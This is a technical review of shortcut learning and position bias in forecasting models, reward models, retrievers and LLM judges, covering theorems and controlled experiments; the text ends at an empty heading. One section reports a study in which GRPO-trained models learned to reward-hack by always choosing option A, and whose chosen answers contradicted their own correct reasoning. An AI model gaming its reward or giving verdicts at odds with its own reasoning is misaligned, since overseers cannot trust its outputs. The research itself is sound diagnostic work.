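# Shortcut learning and positional bias in learned forecasting and evaluation models

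## What shortcuts and position bias are

Shortcut learning happens when a model learns to rely on a feature that was merely correlated with the right answer in its training examples. The model scores well while that correlation holds, but its accuracy drops when it doesn't, sometimes to the level of guessing. Position bias is a related fault in models that compare or rank items, where the output changes with an item's position in the input even though the item itself stays the same.

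Both faults are a problem in models that predict or judge. Someone who asks a model which of two experiments will work usually cannot check the answer for months, and has little to rely on except the model's score on past cases. If part of that score came from the order of the options, it overstates the model's ability to predict.

### Origins of the idea

The standard example of a shortcut is Clever Hans, a horse that performed in Germany in the early 1900s and appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching the questioner, whose posture and face relaxed slightly at the correct tap. Hans's owner was unaware of giving these cues. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

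Image classifiers later turned out to take similar shortcuts. Networks trained on images where cows mostly stood on grassland failed to recognise a cow on a beach. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token that technicians place on the patient, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

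Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped such cases under the name "shortcut learning". In a toy example, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures of the same kind but did no better than random guessing once location no longer matched the category. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, count the white pixels, or go by location. No test on pictures of the same kind can tell these rules apart. That includes the usual safeguard in machine learning, testing on a random held-out part of the data, because that part contains the same shortcut.

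### The models in question

A forecasting model predicts an outcome that is not yet known. An evaluation model scores or compares outputs. The evidence covers several types, which differ most in the source of their training labels (the right answers they learn from).

Event forecasters take a question and give a probability for each possible outcome. The forecaster in *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) receives a question and a forecast date, searches news articles published up to that date, and reports its probabilities. Its labels are the outcomes of 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. Training rewards a low Brier score, which is the squared distance between the probabilities and what happened. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) write in *Future-as-Label* that "the passage of time provides labels that require no annotation."

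Models that forecast research results do something similar for experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave a model a research goal and descriptions of two ideas, and asked which idea would win on more benchmarks. The labels came from the result tables of published papers, with 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) studies the same task with a much smaller, 8-billion-parameter model.

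Click predictors estimate which results users will click, given a query and a list of results. Rankers trained on clicks use the same records to decide what to show first. The labels come from logs of user behaviour, so they are affected by position. Users look at the top of a list more than at the bottom, and a good result far down may get no clicks. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) therefore treats a click as requiring both that the user looked at the result and that they found it relevant.

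A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. It learns from people's choices between two responses, and developers often use its score to train another model. According to *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), limited preference data cannot separate the true reward, meaning what people actually value, from wrong alternatives that fit the same choices. Rewarding length is a well-known wrong alternative, which *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) lists along with rewarding answers that merely look correct.

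Model judges are language models prompted to grade or compare answers. They are popular because they cost far less than human annotators, and their uses include ranking chatbots and filtering documents. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) had them pick the sounder of two experiment designs, one taken from a published paper and one with a flaw added. A model judge often has no training labels for the comparison it makes, in which case any preferences about order or style must come from its earlier training, its architecture or the prompt.

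### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a definition that fits all these models. Split the input into a core part *c* and a spurious part *s*, and call the outcome *y*. The part *s* is spurious if both of these hold:

- in training, P(*y* | *c*, *s*) ≠ P(*y* | *c*)
- in deployment, P(*y* | *c*, *s*) = P(*y* | *c*)

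For somebody who already knows the core features, a spurious feature carries extra information about the outcome in the training data but none once the model is in use. A shortcut is a prediction rule that relies on a spurious feature. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, note that the literature mostly treats "spurious" and "shortcut" as synonyms. The distinction is useful because a dataset can contain a spurious feature that a particular model ignores.

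For example, suppose a dataset contains 1,000 past comparisons between two research ideas, and the winner was listed first in 700 of them. If a coin flip decides the order in future comparisons, the rule "pick the first idea" scores 70% on the past pairs and 50% on new ones.

Suppose the model also reads the two descriptions, and this reading favours the winner 60% of the time, whichever position the winner is in. When the reading favours the second idea, the odds that the first idea won are 0.7 × 0.4 to 0.3 × 0.6, or 28 to 18, so the first idea is still more likely to have won. The most accurate rule on the past pairs is therefore to ignore the content and always pick the first idea. On new pairs this rule scores 50%, while using the content alone would score 60%.

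With a better reading, one that is right 80% of the time, the same odds become 14 to 24. The model now picks whichever idea the content favours and scores 80% on old and new pairs alike. However, it still uses the shortcut. A model fitted to the past pairs will report 90% confidence when the favoured idea stands first and 63% when it stands second, while the correct figure on new pairs is 80% in both cases. Its probabilities would reveal the problem, but its accuracy and its choices under a reversed order would not.

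The condition about already knowing the core features affects which features count as spurious. Perhaps the winners were listed first because whoever wrote up the pairs began with the newer idea, and newer ideas tend to win. If newness fully explains the pattern, a model that already accounts for newness gains nothing from the order, so the order is not a spurious feature for that model. Taken literally, the condition also excludes some cases that everyone calls shortcuts. Shape determines whether a picture shows a star or a moon, so location adds no information, but the network relied on location anyway. The definition works better if "core features" means whatever the model has extracted from the input so far, which is very little early in training.

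### Three questions that people confuse

Claiming that a shortcut is harmful requires separate evidence that the feature is predictive in the data, that the model uses it, and that using it does harm in deployment. People often show only that the feature is predictive and conclude that it does harm.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, distinguished between whether a cue predicts the answer and whether a model uses it. Their task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or neither. Crowdworkers had written the second sentences and left traces of the intended answer in the wording. A partial-input baseline, a model that saw only the second sentence, got 70% right, so the traces were predictive. A model that saw both sentences got 91%.

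To test whether the better model also relied on the traces, the researchers took examples that a weak model could already answer and rewrote the first sentence by hand so that the correct answer changed. They left the second sentence, including its traces, unchanged. For five of the six kinds of change, the model with both sentences gave the new correct answer in 76% to 90% of cases. When the answer changed from "neither" to "follows", it did so in only 42%. Unlike the 70% baseline, this test could show that the model was mostly using the context, and that the traces may still have influenced some of its answers.

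Whether relying on a correlated feature is harmful is a separate question, because some reliance can be the right policy. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and bright nights. The moon's phase drives both, and the link is stable enough that a model could predict one from the other fairly well. They surveyed the literature and found four reasons for calling a correlation "spurious": the feature is irrelevant to the task, it does not generalise to new data, a human would not use it, or using it is socially harmful. The formal definition above covers only the second.

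In language, a good model sometimes needs a feature that can also act as a shortcut. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) contrasts a director's name in a film review with the word "not". Swapping the name should not change the verdict on the film, so a good model ignores it. The word "not" often changes the meaning, so a good model has to use it, and goes wrong only if it ignores the rest of the sentence. Length in a reward model may well be a mixture of the two, because a longer answer can contain more content or just padding. For this sort of reason, Hermann and colleagues measure how far a model's reliance on a shortcut feature exceeds that of a statistically optimal classifier, rather than counting all reliance as a fault.

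Whether position is spurious also depends on what the model is for. A model that predicts clicks on a results page should use each result's displayed position, because position affects clicks. But position is misleading for a model that has to find the most relevant result.

The harm from a shortcut can sometimes be measured directly. Tanaka and colleagues used numerical features of a problem to predict which of two search algorithms would do better on it. They then stretched the problem's scale. This does not affect the algorithms, which only compare values and don't use their size, so the correct predictions stayed the same. But the model's R², the share of variation it explains, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to features that the stretching doesn't change scored 0.45 both times. Using the scale-dependent features as a shortcut therefore raised R² by 0.40 at the original scale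 and lowered it by 0.22 after the stretching.

### Where a position preference comes from

A model can also use the order of its options when order predicted nothing in its training data, because some architectures favour certain positions before any labels are used. Most language models process text through a causal mask, which lets each word draw only on the words before it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that this mask biases attention toward the beginning of the input, whatever the input contains, and that the bias grows with the number of layers. The proof concerns attention inside the network and does not by itself show which of two answers a judge will prefer. In a supporting experiment from *Lost in the Middle* (2025), a network that works through a list in one direction learned to recall the start of the list best, while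 T5, which reads in both directions, showed no such preference after training on the same task.

Training data can affect position bias just as strongly. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trained eight models to find documents for a query, varying only where the relevant passage appeared in the document. Every model came to favour the position where the passage appeared most often in its training data. Spreading the passages evenly across positions reduced the models' sensitivity to position by 56–87%, though some models kept traces of their initial tendencies.

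A position preference is strictly a shortcut only if the model learned it from labels. A preference that comes from the architecture is position bias with no spurious feature behind it. The difference matters mainly for repairs, since balanced data removes the cause of a learned preference but can at best counteract a built-in one. Flip rates don't distinguish the two. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping two summaries flipped the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs across four model judges, and either source could produce those rates. Not all judges have the problem. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports no position bias in any of the 2026 language-model judges it tested.

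If an LLM judge keeps choosing the more elaborate answer, that answer may be better, or the judge may be biased toward elaboration. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that the judge's comparisons alone cannot separate these two explanations. Separating them also requires outside information, such as the effect of a deliberate change to the input or a set of trusted labels, or else a defensible assumption.

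### The kinds of evidence

Researchers study these questions with quite different designs, and much of the disagreement about shortcuts comes from using one design to answer a question that a different design is suited to.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical results | Prove what a simplified model will learn or attend to | Why would a model take a shortcut or favour a position at all? |
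| Planted shortcuts | Add a known link between a feature and the label to the training data | Does such a link cause a model to rely on the feature? |
| Randomised rankings | Show users the same results in shuffled positions | How much of a click is due to position? |
| Order-reversal tests | Show a model the same options in both orders | Does the output depend on order? |
| Counterfactual edits | Change the length or style of a text and hold the rest as fixed as possible | Does the output depend on that feature? |
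| Subset comparisons | Compare accuracy where a suspected shortcut points to the right answer and where it points to the wrong one | Does the model's success vary with the shortcut? |
| Backtests | Ask a forecaster about past events as if they were still open | How well would it have forecast, provided that no later information leaked in? |

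## Why training favours shortcuts and certain positions: mathematical results

Two separate bodies of theory explain why a model might use a shortcut or favour a position. The first shows how a network trained on labels can come to rely on an easy feature when a better one exists. The second shows how the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, gives some positions more influence than others.

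### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues separate two properties of a feature. Its predictivity is the fraction of cases in which it points to the right label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. When a network compares two research ideas, their order is highly available because the network can read it directly from the input, but their quality is much less available because extracting it takes some understanding of both descriptions.

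To vary the two properties independently, the researchers built artificial datasets in which two hidden numbers, one core and one shortcut, each partly predicted the correct class. They multiplied each number by a factor and spread the result across a 100-dimensional input. A larger factor makes a feature more available without changing how often it is right. When both features were right 90% of the time, the trained networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was right less often than the core feature. This bias grew with the number of layers, but networks built only from linear units showed little bias.

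A theorem about very wide two-layer networks explains the contrast. If the units are linear, the network is equally sensitive to both features, whatever their amplification. If they are ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger *aμ*. Here *a* is the feature's amplification and *μ* measures how far apart the feature places the two classes. *μ* rises with predictivity. It is 1.28 for a core feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for a shortcut that is right 85% of the time, so the network is more sensitive to the shortcut once its amplification is more than 1.24 times the core feature's. For a shortcut that is right only 70% of the time, the threshold is 2.4 times.

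The proof replaces the ReLU network with a simpler approximation and assumes that each class forms a tight cluster. The difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative of Hermann and colleagues' measure. The theorem therefore establishes the direction of the preference but little about its size.

Researchers call the tendency to learn simple features before complex ones "simplicity bias". Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition under which it occurs. Let *λ* be the share of training examples in which the shortcut points to the right answer, and let *β*ₛ and *β*꜀ be the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature. The network learns the shortcut faster early in training if

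*β*ₛ(2*λ* − 1) > *β*꜀

The factor 2*λ* − 1 is the share of examples the shortcut gets right minus the share it gets wrong. For the condition to hold, the shortcut has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature at *λ* = 0.9, and more than 2.5 times as strong at *λ* = 0.7. When it holds, the network's expected output is, for an initial period, wrong on every example where the shortcut is wrong, and its loss on those examples is higher than that of a coin flip. At *λ* = 0.5 the factor is zero, so the condition cannot hold. This is the mathematical reason for randomising the order of options in training data.

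This theorem also relies on an approximation for very wide networks and on a data model that cleanly separates the core part of the input from the spurious part. Fazla and Hashemi deliberately do not strictly define "strength", so nobody can look up *β*ₛ and *β*꜀ for a real dataset and check the condition.

### How an easy feature slows down the core feature

Learning the shortcut first also slows the network's learning of the core feature, and *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) shows why. The inputs in the paper are strings of +1s and −1s. The core feature is the product of certain entries and always equals the label. The spurious feature is the product of a smaller set of other entries and agrees with the label in a share *λ* of examples. Products of many entries are hard to learn because no smaller group of those entries gives any information about the result.

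The gradient determines how training changes each weight. At the start, the gradient for the spurious feature is roughly (2*λ* − 1)*n*^((*c*−*s*)/2) times the gradient for the core feature, where *n* is the length of the string and *c* and *s* are the numbers of entries in the core and spurious products. Unless *λ* is close to one half, the model therefore starts out learning the simpler feature much faster.

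Now suppose that *λ* = 0.9 and that one part of the network has learned the shortcut while the rest has learned nothing. The best the network can do is to give 90% confidence to whatever the shortcut indicates. Under the usual logistic loss, each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong answer:

- The shortcut is right in 90% of examples, and each contributes with a weight of 0.1, which makes 0.09 in total.
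- The shortcut is wrong in 10% of examples, and each contributes with a weight of 0.9, which also makes 0.09.

The sum is 0.18. Without a spurious correlation, the network would start at 50% confidence, every example would have a weight of 0.5, and the sum would be 0.5. The core feature's gradient is therefore 0.18 / 0.5 = 0.36 times what it would otherwise be. In general, the factor is 4*λ*(1 − *λ*).

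The proof in the appendix shows that the factor 4λ(1−λ) multiplies the gradient, so the cut is 64%. The lemma's wording, "4λ(1−λ) smaller", could also be read as a cut of 36%.

The factor is 0.96 at *λ* = 0.6 and 0.75 at *λ* = 0.75, but only 0.04 at *λ* = 0.99. So a moderately reliable shortcut hardly slows learning of the core feature, while a nearly perfect one almost stops it. This fits the simulations by Qiu and colleagues, in which the core feature's learning time barely changed with *λ* up to a threshold and then rose steeply. Their networks learned the core feature perfectly even at *λ* = 0.99 when given unlimited new examples, but with limited data the slower learning led to worse final performance.

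The network also keeps the shortcut after it has learned the core feature. Let *γ*꜀ and *γ*ₛ be how strongly its output follows each feature. With *φ* as the logistic function, the loss is

−*λ* log *φ*(*γ*꜀ + *γ*ₛ) − (1 − *λ*) log *φ*(*γ*꜀ − *γ*ₛ)

At *λ* = 0.9, the value of *γ*ₛ that minimises this loss is 2.20 when the network has not learned the core feature at all, and about 1.10 when *γ*꜀ is very large. In the second case, the core feature decides the answer but the shortcut still shifts the model's confidence, as in the earlier example of a model that picked the better idea but was more confident in it when it came first.

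The factor of 4*λ*(1 − *λ*) describes one idealised moment, when the network has fully learned the shortcut and the rest of its output is close to zero. The slowdown eases later in training. Networks can also learn the two features at the same time, as they did when Qiu and colleagues used features with a staircase structure, where learning a simple part helps with the next. This is a problem for repair methods that stop training early and treat the network's mistakes as the cases where the shortcut fails. On the staircase data, the examples these methods picked out overlapped poorly with the cases where the shortcut actually failed.

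### A proof for a whole training run

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a two-layer ReLU network from its random starting weights to the end of training. The network learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. Each input has *d* entries of +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ (the XOR problem), and neither entry alone helps predict it. The third entry is the shortcut, which agrees with the label in a fraction *λ* of examples. (The paper uses *λ* for the fraction that disagree.) The remaining entries are noise.

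Training goes through three phases:

1. **Phase Ia** is very short. Each neuron has one weight on the shortcut and another on its own output, and these start with random signs. Training brings the two signs into agreement.
2. **Phase Ib** is the period of exponential growth in the weight on the shortcut. The weights on the XOR signal can grow at a similar rate, but the constant push that gets them started is smaller by a factor of about √*d*. By the end of this phase the network's answer is almost always just the third entry.
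3. **Phase II** takes up most of the run. The network is now right by a wide margin wherever the shortcut is right, so these examples contribute little to the gradient. Growth of the shortcut slows down, and growth of the XOR signal becomes exponentially weaker.

Training lasts about as many steps as the same kind of network would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. At the end, accuracy is close to 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and close to 0% where it disagrees.

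This result holds only for an extremely reliable shortcut, because the proof requires the share of disagreeing examples to shrink faster than 1/log *d* as the inputs get longer. The proof also requires new examples at every step, large batches and small starting weights. In a real dataset the share of disagreeing examples is fixed, and LaBonte and Muthukumar have only simulations and a simplified calculation for that case. In simulations with 100 entries, a large enough share of disagreeing examples allowed several neurons to learn the XOR signal at around step 500, while others kept the shortcut.

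The calculation follows a single neuron, in which the XOR signal grows at a rate of 2*λ*(1 − *λ*) log(*λ*/(1 − *λ*)). This rate is 0.40 at *λ* = 0.9 and 0.09 at *λ* = 0.99. The core feature eventually overtakes the shortcut in both cases, but it grows more than four times more slowly at *λ* = 0.99. Whether a real model reaches that point would depend on the amount of data and the length of training.

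### How causal masking favours early tokens

Transformers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and process them in a stack of layers. In each layer, attention gives every token a weighted average of itself and the tokens before it, because the causal mask excludes later tokens.

If each token in a three-token text divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it, the last token's representation after one layer consists of one third of each token. In the second layer, the last token attends to the middle token again, and half of the middle token's representation now comes from the first token. The first token therefore contributes to the last one both directly and through the middle one, and its share rises to 61%, then to 79% after a third layer.

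The theorem by Wu and colleagues mentioned earlier also covers unequal attention. As the number of layers *t* grows, the first token's share approaches 100%. The share of the token at position *j* is at most *C*(1 − (*j* − 1)*ε*)^*t*, where *C* and *ε* are positive constants. The proof depends on the softmax function, which turns attention scores into weights and never produces a weight of zero, so every token gives the first one some weight. Limiting each token to a window of recent tokens slows the convergence but doesn't prevent it. The theorem assumes that the weight matrices stay within fixed bounds and that the network consists of attention alone. Real transformers have other components, and two of them counteract the mask's effect.

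### What pulls towards recent tokens

Positional encodings give the network the relative positions of tokens. One encoding, ALiBi, lowers the attention score by an amount *m* for each token of distance, so attention within a layer falls exponentially with distance. But with more layers, a distant token can reach the current one by more routes. Combining the two effects, Wu and colleagues found that in a network of *t* layers, influence peaks at a distance of about *t*/(*eᵐ* − 1) tokens. With *m* = 0.1, this is 95 tokens back in a 10-layer network and 285 in a 30-layer one. RoPE, another popular encoding, rotates the representations by an angle that depends on position and produces a much weaker decay.

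This calculation gives a single hump, or a steady preference for the beginning if the text is shorter than the peak distance. Experimenters often find a U-shape instead, where models use information at the start and end of a text better than information in the middle. In the small networks that Wu and colleagues trained, a U-shape appeared only when the answer in the training data was at the first or last position.

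Residual connections can produce the U-shape without such data. A transformer layer adds the result of attention to the token's existing representation, so some of the token's own content remains. The table below extends the three-token example to a network in which each new representation is half attention result and half existing representation. It shows the percentage of the last token's representation that comes from the first, middle and last tokens.

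| Layers | Attention only (first / middle / last) | With residual connections (first / middle / last) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 / 33 / 33 | 17 / 17 / 67 |
| 2 | 61 / 28 / 11 | 32 / 24 / 44 |
| 3 | 79 / 18 / 4 | 45 / 25 / 30 |

With residual connections, the middle token has the smallest share after two and three layers. The mask increases the first token's share, and the residual connections preserve part of the last token. Both effects are weaker for the middle token.

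Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) proved general versions of these three tendencies in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. Causal masking shifts influence towards early tokens with each layer, while stronger residual connections and positional encodings that favour nearby tokens shift it towards recent ones. The proofs assume that later tokens attend, on balance, to later positions, which was very nearly true in the models tested. The results don't guarantee a U-shape, because the outcome depends on the relative strengths of the three tendencies.

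The same paper revisits the collapse onto the first token. It considers the fraction of each layer's output that comes from attention, summed over infinitely many layers. Later tokens keep some influence if this sum is finite, but the first token ends up with all of it if the sum is infinite. The half-and-half network in the table has an infinite sum, so it collapses too, only more slowly. Real models have a few dozen layers, so in practice the first token's influence depends on how far the collapse has gone by the last layer.

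To test the theory, Herasimchyk and colleagues used ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters on several text collections, for 30 combinations of model and dataset. They estimated *wₜ* in each layer from the relative sizes of the attention output and the existing representation, then calculated how much influence each position should have. They compared this with how strongly the probability of the predicted next token responded to small changes in each input token. The average distance between the calculated and measured influence was 0.09, on a scale where 1 means moving all the influence from one end of the text to the other. The distance was 0.62 when they left out residual connections and 0.60 when they set *wₜ* to one half in every layer. They also strengthened or weakened attention in six of the models, and the theory correctly predicted the direction of the resulting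 shift in all 24 comparisons.

This is good evidence that the theory describes how position affects influence in trained models. It is weaker evidence that architecture alone creates the pattern, because *wₜ* came from trained models, as did the attention patterns for the five RoPE models. The evidence from the five ALiBi models is stronger, because the researchers removed all content from the attention scores and kept only the mask and the fixed distance penalties.

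### Bias before any training

Transformers can be biased towards certain tokens before any training. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random sequences of tokens to transformers with random weights and recorded which token each network predicted next. Without bias, the predictions would be spread roughly evenly over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. In one small network, the most commonly predicted token came up 58.5 times as often as the most frequent token in a random draw. A network with 1.2 billion parameters predicted the same token for 10.2% of its inputs. The effect was far weaker in a small network modelled on LLaMA-2, which predicted no token for more than 0.09% of its inputs.

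The token a model initially favours depends on the random seed. Li and colleagues trace this preference to the layers between the attention steps, which process each token separately. The functions in these layers treat positive and negative inputs differently, which pushes the representations of unrelated texts in a common direction. Attention then strengthens the effect by averaging. Enough of the initial preferences survives training to distinguish two models that differ only in their seed.

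This is a preference for certain outputs rather than certain positions. The two could look alike in a model judge that answers "A" for the first option and "B" for the second, because a preference for the token "A" would favour whichever option comes first. The experiments with random sequences don't show whether this happens in real judges. The paper makes one direct connection to position, linking a difference between positions that exists before training to attention sinks. These are positions, often the first, that attract a lot of attention whatever they contain.

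### Why the theorems cannot predict a particular model's bias

Applying the theory of training to real models requires quantities that are mostly unknown. The reliability of an order cue is the exception, because anyone with the dataset can calculate it. In the earlier example, the winner came first in 700 of 1,000 pairs, so *λ* = 0.7 and 4*λ*(1 − *λ*) = 0.84, a mild slowdown. But there is no agreed measure of how available a research idea's quality is to a network, so the two features cannot be compared. The XOR proof also assumes random initial weights, whereas developers usually build forecasters and reward models from language models that have already learned many features. An idea's quality may be much more available to such a model than to a randomly initialised network.

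The transformer theory predicts influence, not preference. If the first answer has more influence on a judge, both its strengths and its mistakes may count for more. The options in a comparison are also long passages that usually follow an instruction, in which case the first token belongs to neither. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and task performance to future work. Training data can also override the architecture's tendencies, as it did in the document-retrieval models described earlier.

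## Experiments that plant a shortcut in the training data

The theorems depend on quantities that nobody can measure, but experimenters can set how often a feature accompanies the right answer and train real models on that data. If two training sets differ only in this correlation, any consistent difference between the resulting models comes from it.

### Moving the evidence in document retrieval

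Yu and colleagues tested eight dense retrievers, varying where in a document the answer to a search query appeared. A dense retriever turns the query and each document into vectors and ranks the documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's.

To build the training data, the researchers cut Wikipedia articles into three equal parts and used GPT-4o-mini to write queries that only one given part could answer. Because GPT-4o-mini sometimes failed at this, they had three ranking models score every query against all three parts. They kept a query only if all three models scored the intended part highest by a clear margin, which left about 481,000 of 2.9 million queries. In an audit, a language model found the answer only in the intended part for 90% of the queries they kept.

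The researchers drew four training sets from this pool. The evidence was always at the beginning of the document in one set, in the middle in another and at the end in a third. Each of these three sets had 8,189 examples from each of five ranges of document length, or 40,945 in total. The fourth set divided the evidence equally among the three positions and had 40,935 examples, because 8,189 is not divisible by three. The researchers trained eight pretrained models on each set, which produced 32 retrievers. For each model, only the training data differed between runs.

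The main score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher the nearer the right document comes to the top of the first ten results. Yu and colleagues calculated it separately for each location of the evidence, then summarised the spread with the Position Sensitivity Index (PSI):

PSI = 1 − (lowest score ÷ highest score)

A PSI of 0 means the retriever does equally well wherever the evidence appears in the passage. The table shows results for one model, Qwen3-0.6B, on a test that groups questions by how many characters into the passage the answer starts. The scores are averages over three draws of the training data.

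| Evidence in training | 0–100 | 100–200 | 200–300 | 300–400 | 400–500 | 500+ | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 0.688 | 0.645 | 0.574 | 0.514 | 0.475 | 0.399 | 0.420 |
| Middle | 0.549 | 0.649 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.636 | 0.514 | 0.282 |
| End | 0.402 | 0.442 | 0.497 | 0.574 | 0.663 | 0.704 | 0.429 |
| Spread evenly | 0.615 | 0.642 | 0.659 | 0.667 | 0.672 | 0.630 | 0.088 |

In the first row, the lowest score is 0.399 and the highest is 0.688, so the PSI is 1 − 0.399/0.688 = 0.42. This means the retriever loses 42% of its best score when the answer is in the position where it scores lowest. (The last column averages the PSIs of the three runs, so it can differ slightly from a PSI calculated from the averaged scores.) The PSI uses only the highest and lowest scores and ignores which positions produced them, so the beginning and end rows have almost the same PSI even though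 their biases are opposite. A retriever that is equally bad at every position would also get a PSI of 0, so the PSI has to be read alongside the average score. Here the evenly trained model also had the best average, 0.648 compared with 0.628 for the next best model.

The bias reversed when the data did in all eight models, as in the table. Some of the models attend in both directions and others have a causal mask, so the architectural tendencies described earlier did not determine the direction of the bias.

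Training on balanced data reportedly cut sensitivity by 56–87% relative to the most sensitive of each model's three skewed versions. GPT-2-medium, for example, had a PSI of 0.592 after training on beginnings and 0.080 after training on balanced data, a cut of 86%. Relative to each model's least sensitive skewed version, the cut was 23–76%. Balanced data helped in every case, but the size of the benefit depends on how badly skewed the alternative is.

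Several checks suggest that the models learned position rather than something correlated with it, such as the style of opening paragraphs. The researchers moved the same piece of evidence to the beginning, middle or end of documents, keeping the rest of the text. For ModernBERT-base, this shifted the skewed models' average scores by 25 to 38 points out of 100, and the balanced model's by less than one. The preferences carried over to six languages absent from the fine-tuning data. When the researchers trained BERT with its position information set to zero, the bias towards the beginning or end disappeared, and the model still retrieved documents reasonably well. The effects of position and content were less clearly separated for Qwen3-0.6B trained on beginnings, where position explained 67% of the variation and the kind of content explained 28%.

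Some models kept traces of their initial tendencies after skewed training. Yu and colleagues moved evidence through ten positions in a document and recorded where the document's vector was most similar to the query's. For GPT-2-medium, this was the last position after all three kinds of skewed training, even training on beginnings. BERT trained on endings peaked at the sixth position, and TinyLlama trained on middles peaked at the first. These traces were too weak to reverse the direction of the rankings.

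Standard benchmarks can hide the shortcut, or even favor models that have it. On three existing retrieval datasets, the models trained on beginnings averaged 0.393, compared with 0.345 for the balanced models. The gap was largest on FEVER, where most of the evidence comes early in the document. The balanced models did better on SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out.

### When the right answer is always A

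In the retrieval data, position helped a model, but it still had to match the content of the query. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) tested a shortcut that was enough on its own to find the correct answer. The researchers turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions, with three wrong options that GPT-4.1-mini wrote to resemble common mistakes. In one version of the 1,266 training questions, the correct answer was always option A. The control version used the same answers in shuffled positions.

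The researchers trained ten models from three families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using three random seeds. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that receive more than the group's average reward. The reward depended on giving the correct letter and following the required format, not on the quality of the reasoning. Every reward was accurate, but "choose A" received exactly the same reward as "solve the problem", so *λ* in the earlier notation was 1 and no training example counted against the shortcut.

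The test used 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the share of questions on which it chose A rose from 26% to 94%. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67% after training on shuffled answers, but 26% after training on data where the correct answer was always A, and in that case it chose A 99% of the time. With 135 questions, sampling error alone can move an accuracy of 31% by about 8 percentage points in either direction. The drops in accuracy are far larger than that, but differences of a few points between models could be due to chance.

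The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy and rarely fell back on A, although they received the same rewards. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1-8B was among the larger models tested and it collapsed. Part of the reason may be that GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every sampled answer to a question is right, since all the answers earn the same reward. A model that already solves most problems would then have fewer chances to learn the shortcut. Mishra and colleagues did not test this explanation.

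### Right reasoning, wrong letter

Many of the wrong answers followed correct calculations. In one problem about the difference in price between two juice boxes, Qwen2.5-3B worked out prices of $11 and $9 and a difference of $2, which was option D, but answered A, which was $3. Mishra and colleagues call this reasoning-answer decoupling and measure it as the share of test questions where the model's reasoning reaches the correct answer but the model chooses the wrong option.

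They measured it in two ways. A simple program compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct one, and a model judge assessed whether the reasoning supported the correct solution. The table gives both rates in percent, with the program's first.

| Model | Shuffled answers | Always A | Always A, then 200 steps on shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2 / 11.4 | 28.6 / 42.7 | 17.8 / 25.4 |
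| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 / 5.7 | 19.3 / 65.9 | 0.0 / 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2 / 2.5 | 1.7 / 5.4 | 0.0 / 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5 / 2.2 | 15.6 / 29.1 | 1.2 / 11.1 |

The two measures differ widely for Qwen2.5-3B, so its true rate is uncertain, but both rose sharply. Its low accuracy therefore did not mean that it had forgotten how to do maths. Even when a model judge's written justification is sound, its verdict may not follow from it.

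The training schedule may have contributed to the decoupling. The models first learned to give a letter with no reasoning, then to give the letter before the reasoning, and only in the last stage to reason first. During the first two stages, the choice could not depend on written reasoning. The schedule cannot be the only cause, because the control models went through the same stages and showed little decoupling.

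### Spread and partial recovery

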